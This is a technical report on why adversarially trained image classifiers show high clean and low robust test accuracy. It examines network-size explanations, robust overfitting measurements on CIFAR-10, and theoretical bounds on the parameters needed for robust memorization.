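# Network Size as an Explanation of High Clean and Low Robust Accuracy after Adversarial Training

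## Clean accuracy and robust accuracy after adversarial training

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to assign the same class to an image after small, deliberately chosen changes. It replaces or supplements each training image with an altered version that the current classifier handles badly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually allow changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each pixel value. A neural network trained this way classifies more than 80% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy under attack can approach 100% on its training images but is near 50% on test images.

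One explanation for this pattern is network size. A network of moderate size can classify ordinary images accurately and robustly memorize its training images, but robustness on new images may require far more parameters than any practical network has.

### Adversarial examples and how training uses them

If a classifier gets an image $x$ right, an adversarial example at $x$ is another valid image $x'$, within a fixed distance $\delta$ of $x$, that the same classifier gets wrong. The allowed images form a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, so the ball is a cube. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the change. The radii are not comparable across norms. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives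 a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 128/255 common in the same experiments.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a minimization over a maximization. For training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, the problem is

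$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p \le \delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i).$$

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training against that attack. Since the inner maximum has no closed formula for a deep network, Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

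$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x'} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the ball back into it. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss at the resulting images, and the cycle begins again with the next batch.

Measuring robustness involves the same maximization. To be certain that no allowed perturbation of an image causes a misclassification, researchers would have to search the ball exhaustively, which is impractical for large networks. They instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This count can only overestimate the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one did not. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against a single-step gradient attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and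 45.8% against twenty.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into a test called AutoAttack, to make measured robust accuracy depend less on the choice of attack. A network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Of 49 published networks without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their creators had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

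### Three errors and the CGRO classifier

The theory mostly treats two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and the sign of $f(x)$ as the prediction. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of the data and $S$ a training set of $N$ examples. The clean test error is

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{sgn} f(x) \ne y\big],$$

the robust test error is

$$L^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \delta,\; \mathrm{sgn} f(x') \ne y\big],$$

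and the robust training error is the same quantity averaged over the training set,

$$L^{\delta}_{S}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x_i\|_p \le \delta,\; \mathrm{sgn} f(x') \ne y_i\big].$$

Each accuracy is one minus the corresponding error. Because $x' = x$ is always allowed, robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy on the same data.

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, gave the pattern a formal definition. A CGRO classifier (for clean generalization, robust overfitting) has

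$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = o(1), \qquad L^{\delta}_{S}(f) = o(1), \qquad L^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Omega(1)$$

as the input dimension $d$ grows. In words, the clean test error and the robust training error shrink to zero, and the robust test error stays above some fixed positive number. The definition concerns a sequence of problems in ever higher dimension, so no single network on CIFAR-10 can strictly satisfy or violate it. It idealizes the measurements, in which clean test error is low without being close to zero.

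*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports a full set of these measurements for CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, clean and robust accuracy were both 100% on the training set, but 87.3% and 45.8% on the test set. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean and 3.5% robust test accuracy. Adversarial training thus raised robust test accuracy by about 42 points and lowered clean test accuracy by about eight, but robust test accuracy was still 54 points below robust training accuracy.

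That difference is called the robust generalization gap. Its size depends on the attack, so a fair comparison uses the same attack on both sets. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten steps of PGD on both. A poor classifier can also have a small gap. For example, a classifier that puts every CIFAR-10 image in the same class has a gap of zero, but its accuracy is only 10% with or without an attack.

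The gap also varies with the dataset. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found only a small gap on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where robust test accuracy was around 90%. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified every training image under attack, but its robust test accuracy was 47%.

### What happens during training

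*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) established how these accuracies develop. It covers the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The networks were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Rice and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with ten times the basic width for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a smaller ResNet-18 for most of the other experiments.

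Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, with the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction. It then declined to 48.6%, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling and clean test accuracy rose slightly. The table gives the ℓ∞ results, with the reported errors converted to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint, or saved state of the network, with the highest robust test accuracy, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

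| Dataset | Radius | Robust test accuracy, best | Robust test accuracy, last | Clean test accuracy, best | Clean test accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three datasets of small images, the decline was smaller under ℓ2 perturbations, between 1.2 and 5.7 points. The ImageNet results warrant more caution because Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released networks, accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, and clean accuracy fell along with robust accuracy. The combination of stable clean accuracy and falling robust accuracy is clearest on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

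The robust accuracies come from PGD attacks of ten steps, or five on ImageNet, so they are somewhat too high. Croce and Hein ran the stronger AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from the same study and measured a robust accuracy of 53.4%, down from the reported 58%. The correction widens the gap between the network's robust accuracy and its clean accuracy of 85.3%.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy could overstate that accuracy. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping training where accuracy on those images was highest. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, which produced smoother accuracy curves with a lower peak and the same decline.

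Later experiments reproduce the decline in robust accuracy. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200, and the decline was much milder at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, speeds up the early part of adversarial training but does not remove the late decline.

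### Two meanings of robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues introduced the term "robust overfitting" for the decline in robust test performance after the best checkpoint, and Wei and colleagues use it in the same way. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use it for the robust generalization gap, and the "RO" in CGRO also has this meaning. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, treat low robust training error alongside high robust test error as closely related to, but separate from, robust test performance that gets worse as training continues.

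On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy exceeds robust test accuracy by 29.3 points at the best checkpoint and by 38.0 points at the end of training. Stopping at the best checkpoint avoids the 8.2-point drop in robust accuracy that follows, but most of the gap remains.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that changes the objective of the attack used during training. In experiments with this method, robust test accuracy no longer declines as training continues, so the last checkpoint is about as good as the best. However, the best checkpoint is only about as good as that of older methods.

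The two do share one feature. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the test images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but incorrectly at its last. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classifies more than 95% of them correctly. Late in training, the decision boundary moves closer to these images but crosses few of them.

An explanation based on network size fits one of the two phenomena better than the other. The network has the same number of parameters at epoch 108 as at epoch 200, and it can represent the better classifier of epoch 108, so a shortage of parameters cannot by itself explain why training moves away from that classifier. A shortage could explain why robust accuracy is so far below clean accuracy even at the best checkpoint. But Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint had a higher robust training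 error than the last one at every network width they tried, which complicates this explanation. The full CGRO pattern, with nearly perfect robust accuracy on the training set, appears at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint.

### Network size, separation and the existence of a robust classifier

The theorems about size concern ReLU networks, which alternate between linear maps (with an added constant) and the function $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, applied to each coordinate. For example, $|z| = \sigma(z) + \sigma(-z)$ is a ReLU network with two hidden units. A network's size is its number of parameters (weights and biases). A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has nine weights and four biases, so its size is 13.

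A second measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows at most polynomially with size, so a proof can show that many parameters are needed by showing that the classifier must meet many independent requirements.

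Separation, written $2\varepsilon$, is the smallest distance between two points of different classes. If one class consists of brightness values from 0 to 0.2 and the other of values from 0.8 to 1, the separation is 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. A perturbation radius of $\delta = 0.15$ then gives a robustness ratio $\rho = \delta/\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

When the separation is more than twice the perturbation radius, some function classifies everything robustly. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two classes and $d(x, A)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$. Li and colleagues use the function

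$$f^*(x) = \frac{d(x,B) - d(x,A)}{d(x,A) + d(x,B)},$$

which is positive wherever $A$ is nearer than $B$. Take a point $x$ in $A$ and move it by at most $\delta$ to $x'$. Then $d(x', A) \le \delta$, because $x$ itself is that close. Every point of $B$ was at least $2\varepsilon$ away from $x$, so by the triangle inequality it is at least $2\varepsilon - \delta$ away from $x'$, and this is more than $\delta$. The function is still positive at $x'$. The same argument with the classes exchanged covers $B$, so the robust test error of $f^*$ is zero. Some such condition is unavoidable. If two points of different classes lie within $2\delta$ of each other, their midpoint is an allowed perturbation of both, and any classifier is wrong about one of them.

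The argument does not show how large the network must be. The formula for $f^*$ is short only because it takes the distances to the two classes as given, and a network would have to compute them. Suppose the data are the corners of a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Any two corners are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a robust classifier exists for every radius below 1/2, however the corners are labeled. But if the labels follow no pattern, describing that classifier amounts to listing all $2^d$ labels.

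In this example, clean classification is just as hard as robust classification, unlike on CIFAR-10. The size gap requires data on which clean classification is easy and robust classification is hard. Li and Li proved that such distributions exist. On them, a CGRO classifier needs a number of parameters polynomial in $d$, plus roughly $Nd$ to memorize the training set, while a robust classifier needs exponentially many.

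Researchers disagree about whether this is what limits real networks, and they interpret the same measurement differently. Raghunathan and colleagues took 100% robust training accuracy as a sign that networks in use are expressive enough, and turned to the number of training examples for an explanation. Li and colleagues answer in effect that fitting a finite training set does not require a large network and reveals little about accuracy on new points. They conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from limits in the expressive power of networks, not in existing algorithms. It remains unclear whether the size gap produces the pattern seen on CIFAR-10. A robust network of practical size may instead exist, but there may be too little data to identify it, or training may settle on a different network.

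## How a network of moderate size can memorize its training points robustly

Li and Li derive their bound on the size of a CGRO classifier from an explicit construction. They start with a network that classifies unaltered data well and override its output near each training point.

The construction assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the separation $2\varepsilon$ exceeds twice the perturbation radius, so $\delta < \varepsilon$. It also assumes that some ReLU network $f_{\text{clean}}$ with a number of parameters polynomial in $d$ has a clean test error of $o(1)$ and a robust test error of $\Omega(1)$. This last assumption supplies two of the three properties of a CGRO classifier, so the construction only has to add low robust training error. Li and Li take it from experience with ordinary networks that polynomial size is enough for low clean test error, and the theorem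 does not explain why.

### From a clean classifier to a CGRO classifier

Let $B(x_i,\delta)$ be the ball of allowed perturbations around the training point $x_i$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Li and Li define

$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big(1-\mathbb{1}\big[x\in \textstyle\bigcup_{i} B(x_i,\delta)\big]\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[x\in B(x_i,\delta)\big].$$

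Outside the balls, $f_S$ agrees with the clean classifier. Inside a ball, it returns the label of the training point at the centre. To build a network, they rewrite the function as

$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\|x-x_i\|\le\delta\big],$$

so that each training point contributes one correction term. A ReLU network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. It cannot exactly reproduce the squares in a Euclidean distance, the product in each term or the jump of the indicator, but small subnetworks approximate all of them.

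For the squares, Li and Li use a lemma that Dmitry Yarotsky proved in 2017. The function $g(z) = 2\sigma(z) - 4\sigma(z-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $g$ repeatedly, $s$ times in all, gives a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and

$$z^2 \approx z-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{g_s(z)}{4^s}$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$ on the interval from 0 to 1. Ten sawtooths bring the error below $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Since the error falls exponentially with $m$, an error of $\eta$ takes a subnetwork of size $O(\log(1/\eta))$. Summing $d$ such squares gives an approximate squared distance $t_i(x)\approx\|x-x_i\|^2$ at a cost of $O(d\log(d/\eta))$ parameters.

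A ramp takes the place of the indicator. Any point in the ball of a training point from the other class is at least $2\varepsilon-\delta$ away from $x_i$. The correction for $x_i$ must be fully on up to distance $\delta$ and fully off from distance $2\varepsilon-\delta$, and in between it can fall gradually. Choose $a$ slightly above $\delta^2$ and $b$ slightly below $(2\varepsilon-\delta)^2$, leaving room for the error in $t_i$. Two ReLU units then give the soft indicator

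$$s_i(x)=\frac{\sigma(b-t_i(x))-\sigma(a-t_i(x))}{b-a},$$

which is 1 for $t_i \le a$, 0 for $t_i\ge b$ and linear in between. The room for the ramp is $(2\varepsilon-\delta)^2-\delta^2 = 4\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\delta)$. As the perturbation radius approaches half the separation, this room vanishes and the weights must grow without limit.

The product of $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $s_i(x)$ comes from squares again, through $uv=\tfrac12\big((u+v)^2-u^2-v^2\big)$. With $N$ correction terms, an error below $1/(2N)$ in each keeps the total below $1/2$, and this precision adds only powers of $\log N$ to the cost of a term. One training point thus costs $\tilde O(d)$ parameters, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and $N$ of them cost $\tilde O(Nd)$. Adding the clean classifier gives

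$$\text{poly}(d)+\tilde O(Nd).$$

As Li and colleagues point out, a ReLU network can compute absolute values and maxima exactly. A network with $O(d)$ parameters can therefore compute the ℓ∞ distance, the largest absolute difference between coordinates, without approximation.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the data lie near 100 sites along a horizontal line, numbered 1 to 100, and each site has a fixed label, $+1$ or $-1$. A data point at site $k$ has a horizontal coordinate $u$ within 0.1 of $k$. Its height $v$ is 0.1 if the label is $+1$ and $-0.1$ if it is $-1$. The function $f_{\text{clean}}(u,v)=10v$ classifies every such point correctly from its height alone.

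Let the perturbation radius be 0.3 in Euclidean distance. Points of different classes are at least 0.82 apart, which is more than twice the radius, so a robust classifier exists. The clean classifier is not robust, because moving any data point vertically by 0.2 can take it across the line and reverse the prediction.

The training set has five points. Two lie at site 1, at $(0.95,\,0.1)$ and $(1.05,\,0.1)$, with label $+1$. The other three are $(2,\,-0.1)$ and $(3,\,-0.1)$ with label $-1$, and $(4,\,0.1)$ with label $+1$. Each soft indicator falls from 1 at distance 0.3 to 0 at distance 0.5.

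If the training point $(2,\,-0.1)$ is moved up to $(2,\,0.1)$, the clean classifier gives $+1$, which is wrong. The soft indicator of the training point is still 1 there and all others are 0, so the combined classifier gives $1+(-1-1)\cdot 1=-1$, which is right. A test point at site 57 with label $-1$ lies near $(57,\,-0.1)$, and the clean classifier classifies it correctly. If it is moved up by 0.2, the clean classifier gives $+1$, and no training point is near enough to correct this. If all sites are equally likely, the clean test error is zero and the robust test error is at least 96%.

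### Two gaps in the proof

The next two remarks are this report's own, not Li and Li's. First, Li and Li derive from the separation that the balls around any two training points are disjoint, but the separation only keeps points of different classes apart. Balls of the same class can overlap, as they do at site 1.

Overlaps cause no errors in the first formula for $f_S$, which gives the correct label times the number of overlapping balls, but they can cause errors in the second formula, which the network computes. For example, the point $(1,\,0.35)$ is within 0.3 of both training points at site 1, and the clean classifier gives 3.5 there, which has the correct sign. Each of the two corrections subtracts 2.5, so the result is $-1.5$, which has the wrong sign.

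The repair is to keep the clean classifier's output between $-1$ and $1$ by replacing it with

$$c(x)=\sigma(f_{\text{clean}}(x)+1)-\sigma(f_{\text{clean}}(x)-1)-1.$$

This takes two more ReLU units and never changes the sign. Consider a point within $\delta$ of a training point with label $+1$. All soft indicators of the other class are 0 there. Let $T$ be the sum of the soft indicators of its own class, which is at least 1. The output is

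$$c+(1-c)\,T = 1+(1-c)(T-1)\ \ge\ 1,$$

so any number of overlapping balls leaves the sign correct. The argument for label $-1$ is the same with the signs reversed.

The construction also preserves clean accuracy. An unaltered data point is at least $2\varepsilon$ from every training point of the other class, so only corrections toward its true label can affect it. Multiplying $f_{\text{clean}}$ by a large constant before limiting its range makes $c$ equal to $\pm1$ on nearly all of the data, so small approximation errors cannot flip a correct answer there. Limiting the output also removes the need for the products, because $c(x)+2\sum_i y_i s_i(x)$ has the correct sign in the same places.

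The second gap concerns the robust test error. A CGRO classifier must fail on a fixed share of attacked test points, but each correction also makes the classifier robust near a training point. In the example, five training points cover four of the 100 sites. A training set of 1,000 random points would miss a given site with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the same construction would give a classifier that is robust almost everywhere. The three assumptions allow this case. If the training set contains every possible data point, no CGRO classifier exists, because a robust training error of zero then implies a robust test error of zero.

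The combined classifier keeps almost all of the clean classifier's robust test error if the data are spread out enough. Let $v$ be the robust test error of the clean classifier, and let $q$ be the largest probability that a test point falls within $2\varepsilon$ of any one training point. A vulnerable test point farther than $2\varepsilon$ from all training points stays vulnerable, because no correction overlaps the $\varepsilon$-ball around it. With $N$ training points, the robust test error of the combined classifier is therefore at least $v-Nq$. If the data spread over exponentially many well-separated places, $q$ is exponentially small, so $Nq$ is negligible for a training set of polynomial size. The theorem holds for distributions of this kind.

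### Parameter counts for a finite training set

Li and colleagues had earlier found that robust memorization alone needs only $\tilde O(Nd)$ parameters. Their theorem covers two classes under either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm, for robustness ratios $\rho$ below 1/2. The network has a bump on every training point labeled $+1$. Each bump is above 3/4 inside its point's ball and below $1/(2N)$ in the balls of the other class. Four times the sum of the bumps, minus 5/2, is therefore at least 1/2 in the balls of positive training points and at most $-1/2$ in the balls of negative ones.

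This network classifies everything far from the positive training points as negative, including new positive examples. Its robust training accuracy is perfect, but its clean test accuracy may be near chance. Li and Li add a clean classifier, which lets a single network combine robust memorization with clean generalization.

For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$ pixel values,

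$$Nd = 153{,}600{,}000\approx 1.5\times10^8.$$

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. A Wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the basic width has about 46 million, and one with 70 layers and sixteen times the basic width has about 267 million. A network with $Nd$ parameters is therefore within the range of sizes that researchers train, although it is about three times as large as the 34-layer network.

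The comparison leaves out the constants and logarithms that the notation hides. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, give a count without hidden factors. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they construct a network that robustly memorizes any dataset with any number of classes, at any radius below half the separation. It has

$$(N-1)(12d+5)+2$$

nonzero parameters, a width (the largest number of units in a layer) of $3d+1$ and a depth of $2N+1$ layers. For CIFAR-10 this comes to about 1.8 billion parameters, in a network 9,217 units wide and 100,001 layers deep.

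The construction is exact. For training point $x_i$ with label $y_i\in\{1,2,\dots\}$, the network computes

$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{2\varepsilon-2\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(\sigma(x_{ij}-x_j-\delta)+\sigma(x_j-x_{ij}-\delta)\Big)$$

and outputs the largest of the $E_i(x)$ and 0. Inside the cube around $x_i$, no coordinate differs from $x_i$ by more than $\delta$, so the sum is 0 and $E_i(x)=y_i$. In the cube of a differently labelled training point, at least one coordinate differs by $2\varepsilon-\delta$ or more. The sum is then at least $2\varepsilon-2\delta$, and $E_i(x)$ is at most 0. The maximum over all $i$ is therefore the correct label. Here too, the weights grow without limit as $\delta$ approaches $\varepsilon$. For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid this with a network that finds the nearest training point and lets the output fade with distance from it, which takes $O(Nd\log d)$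 parameters.

These counts are enough for any separated dataset, however irregular its labels. Photographs are easier to fit than the worst case, and networks smaller than $Nd$ reach robust training accuracies near 100% on CIFAR-10, at least against the attacks used to measure them.

Finding a robust memorizer can still be difficult. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two layers and width 2 can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given radius. Their proof encodes a version of the Boolean satisfiability problem in the data. This hardness result covers only very small networks, and an algorithm can construct the large network from their paper in polynomial time. These results don't establish whether gradient-based training finds a similar network.

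### Lower bounds

Li and colleagues also proved that robust memorization of every separated dataset requires $\Omega(\sqrt{Nd})$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{Nd}$ is about 12,400, far below the upper bound. The two bounds also concern different radii. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) write in *The Cost of Robustness* that the original theorem does not specify the ratios to which the lower bound applies. They prove the lower bound under the ℓ2 norm for $\rho\ge\sqrt{1-1/d}$, a threshold of about 0.9998 for CIFAR-10, whereas the upper bound was for ratios below 1/2.

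Their proof shows that robustly memorizing just two points can require a network to fit $d$ arbitrary labels. Let $e_1,\dots,e_d$ be the points at distance 1 from the origin along each positive coordinate axis, and assign them arbitrary labels $z_1,\dots,z_d=\pm1$. The training points are $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ with label $+1$ and $-z$ with label $-1$. They are $2\sqrt d$ apart, so $\varepsilon=\sqrt d$. If $z_j=+1$, then $e_j$ agrees with $z$ in coordinate $j$ and differs from it by 1 in every other coordinate, so it lies at distance $\sqrt{d-1}$ from $z$. If $z_j=-1$, it lies at the same distance from $-z$. A continuous function that memorizes the pair with radius $\sqrt{d-1}$ must therefore give every $e_j$ its assigned label.

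The labels were arbitrary, so networks that can robustly memorize any pair can label these $d$ points in every possible way. Placing $N/2$ such pairs far apart gives $Nd/2$ points, so the family's VC dimension is at least $Nd/2$. Since a ReLU network with $P$ parameters has a VC dimension of $O(P^2)$, $P$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{Nd}$. Using only some of the coordinates extends the argument to smaller ratios $\rho$ and gives a lower bound of $\Omega(\sqrt{N/(1-\rho^2)})$, which at $\rho=1/2$ is only slightly more than $\sqrt N$.

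At moderate ratios, the width of the first layer gives a stronger bound. Yu and colleagues had shown that a network narrower than $d$ cannot robustly memorize every dataset at every ℓ∞ radius below $\varepsilon$. Kim and colleagues made the requirement depend on $\rho$ under the ℓ2 norm. They give the origin one label and the points $e_1,\dots,e_d$ the other, so $\varepsilon=1/2$ and the balls have radius $\rho/2$. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of the first layer, with $m$ rows. If $x$ is in the ball of some $e_j$ and $x'$ is in the ball of the origin, $Wx$ and $Wx'$ must differ, or the network would give both points the same label. The differences $x-x'$ fill a ball of radius $\rho$ around $e_j$, so each $e_j$ must be at least $\rho$ away from the null space of $W$. The null space has dimension at least $d-m$, so the squared distances from the $d$ points to it add up to at most $m$. At least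 one squared distance is therefore at most $m/d$, which gives $\rho^2\le m/d$, or $m\ge\rho^2 d$.

For general $N$, the first layer needs at least $\rho^2\min\{N-1,d\}$ units. At $\rho=1/2$ and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, this is 768 units. Each unit has 3,072 incoming weights, so the first layer alone needs about 2.4 million weights. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so it can have that many units with far fewer parameters.

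### How the cost depends on the perturbation radius

Memorization without robustness takes far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that $\tilde O(d+\sqrt N)$ parameters suffice, in a network only 12 units wide. Their construction projects all training points onto a line, divides them into about $\sqrt N$ groups, and stores each group's positions and labels as the binary digits of two large integers, which serve as weights. The remaining layers read out these digits one after another until a position matches the input.

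This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because the VC dimension rules out any size smaller than order $\sqrt N$. The construction relies on weights with about $\sqrt N$ binary digits and on a minimum distance between all training points, including those of the same class. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) generalizes the construction so that width and depth can vary. It also cites a result that the required size rises to order $N$ if the minimum distance is exponentially small in $N$.

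Such a narrow network is fragile, because projecting many points onto a line or into a few dimensions pushes their balls into one another. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, measured how much width prevents this. They define separation by ℓ2 distance and allow perturbation balls in any ℓp norm. For ℓ2 balls and a width $k$ between 7 and $d+5$, a network can memorize every dataset robustly if

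$$\rho\le\frac{1}{4\sqrt{e\,d}}\,N^{-2/(k-6)},$$

where $e$ is Euler's number. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, a width of 28 is enough for ratios up to about 0.001. Conversely, if $k<d$ and $\rho>4832\,N^{-2/k}$, some dataset defeats every network of width $k$, whatever its depth. A width that grows with $\log N$ is thus both sufficient and necessary if the ratio is not to shrink as the dataset grows. Because of its large constant, however, the second bound excludes only widths of 1 and 2 for a dataset of 50,000 points.

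Kim and colleagues combined these techniques into upper bounds for every ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1 under the ℓ2 norm, using a method that depends on $\rho$.

For $\rho\le 1/(5N\sqrt d)$, the network projects the data into a space of about $\log N$ dimensions and divides that space into a grid. The balls are so small that some shift of the grid places each ball entirely inside one cell. Each cell has a number, and the digit-reading method of Vardi and colleagues stores the label for each number. This takes $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ parameters, plus $d$ for the weights attached to the inputs, the same as without robustness.

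For ratios from there up to $1/(5\sqrt d)$, no single shift avoids all the cell boundaries, so the network groups the training points and shifts the grid separately for each group. This takes $\tilde O(Nd^{1/4}\rho^{1/2})$ parameters, but it leaves thin slabs near the boundaries where the answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues can make these slabs an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. A random perturbation would then almost never land in one, but an attacker who searches the ball still might.

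For larger ratios, the network projects the inputs to about $\rho^2d$ dimensions, just enough to keep the balls of different classes apart, and then uses a construction based on the method of Yu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues obtain $\tilde O(Nd^2\rho^4)$ parameters counting every entry of the weight matrices, or $\tilde O(Nd\rho^2+d)$ counting only the nonzero ones. The table uses the nonzero count throughout. It omits constants and logarithmic factors except in the last row, which is exact.

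| Result | Norm | Robustness ratio | Sufficient parameters | Value for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | none | 0 | $d+\sqrt N$ | 3,300 |
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2 | up to $7.2\times10^{-8}$ | $d+\sqrt N$ | 3,300 |
| Kim and colleagues, with small error | ℓ2 | up to 0.0036 | $d+Nd^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ | up to 25,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2 | above 0.0036 | $d+Nd\rho^2$ | 38 million at $\rho=1/2$ |
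| Li and colleagues | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | below 1/2 | $Nd$ | 150 million |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | below 1 | $(N-1)(12d+5)+2$ | 1.8 billion |

The perturbations for which robustness provably requires no larger network are too small to matter for images. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most $\sqrt d$ apart in ℓ2 distance, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt d/2$. The first range ends at $\rho=1/(5N\sqrt d)$, where the perturbation radius is therefore at most $1/(10N)$, or $2\times10^{-6}$ for CIFAR-10. Changing one pixel value by the smallest possible step, 1/255, moves an image about 2,000 times as far. By the same calculation, the second range ends at a radius of 0.1 or less, so the usual ℓ2 radius of 128/255 is in the third range whatever the separation of the data.

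It is not known at what ratio robust memorization starts to require a larger network than ordinary memorization. For CIFAR-10, the lower bounds on network size exceed the size needed for ordinary memorization only once the ratio reaches about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018. Between $7.2\times10^{-8}$ and 0.018, robustness may or may not require a larger network.

The ranges are narrower for the ℓ∞ norm, because an ℓ∞ ball reaches much farther in Euclidean distance than an ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Kim and colleagues guarantee robustness without extra parameters only for ratios up to $1/(5Nd)$, about $1.3\times10^{-9}$, and none of their constructions goes beyond $1/\sqrt d$. The network of Yu and colleagues works for every ℓ∞ ratio below 1, and its number of nonzero parameters grows only in proportion to $Nd$.

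## Why robust accuracy on new points can require exponentially many parameters

To memorize $N$ training points robustly, a network only has to classify $N$ balls correctly, but to be robust on new points, it has to do so for the balls around all possible data points. A $d$-dimensional space can contain exponentially many balls that do not overlap, and if their labels follow no pattern, a robust classifier must in effect store every label. A classifier that only needs clean accuracy does not have to store them if each data point also contains a weak feature that indicates its class, which a small perturbation can erase. The proofs of the size gap use data of this kind.

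### A fragile feature and a hard function

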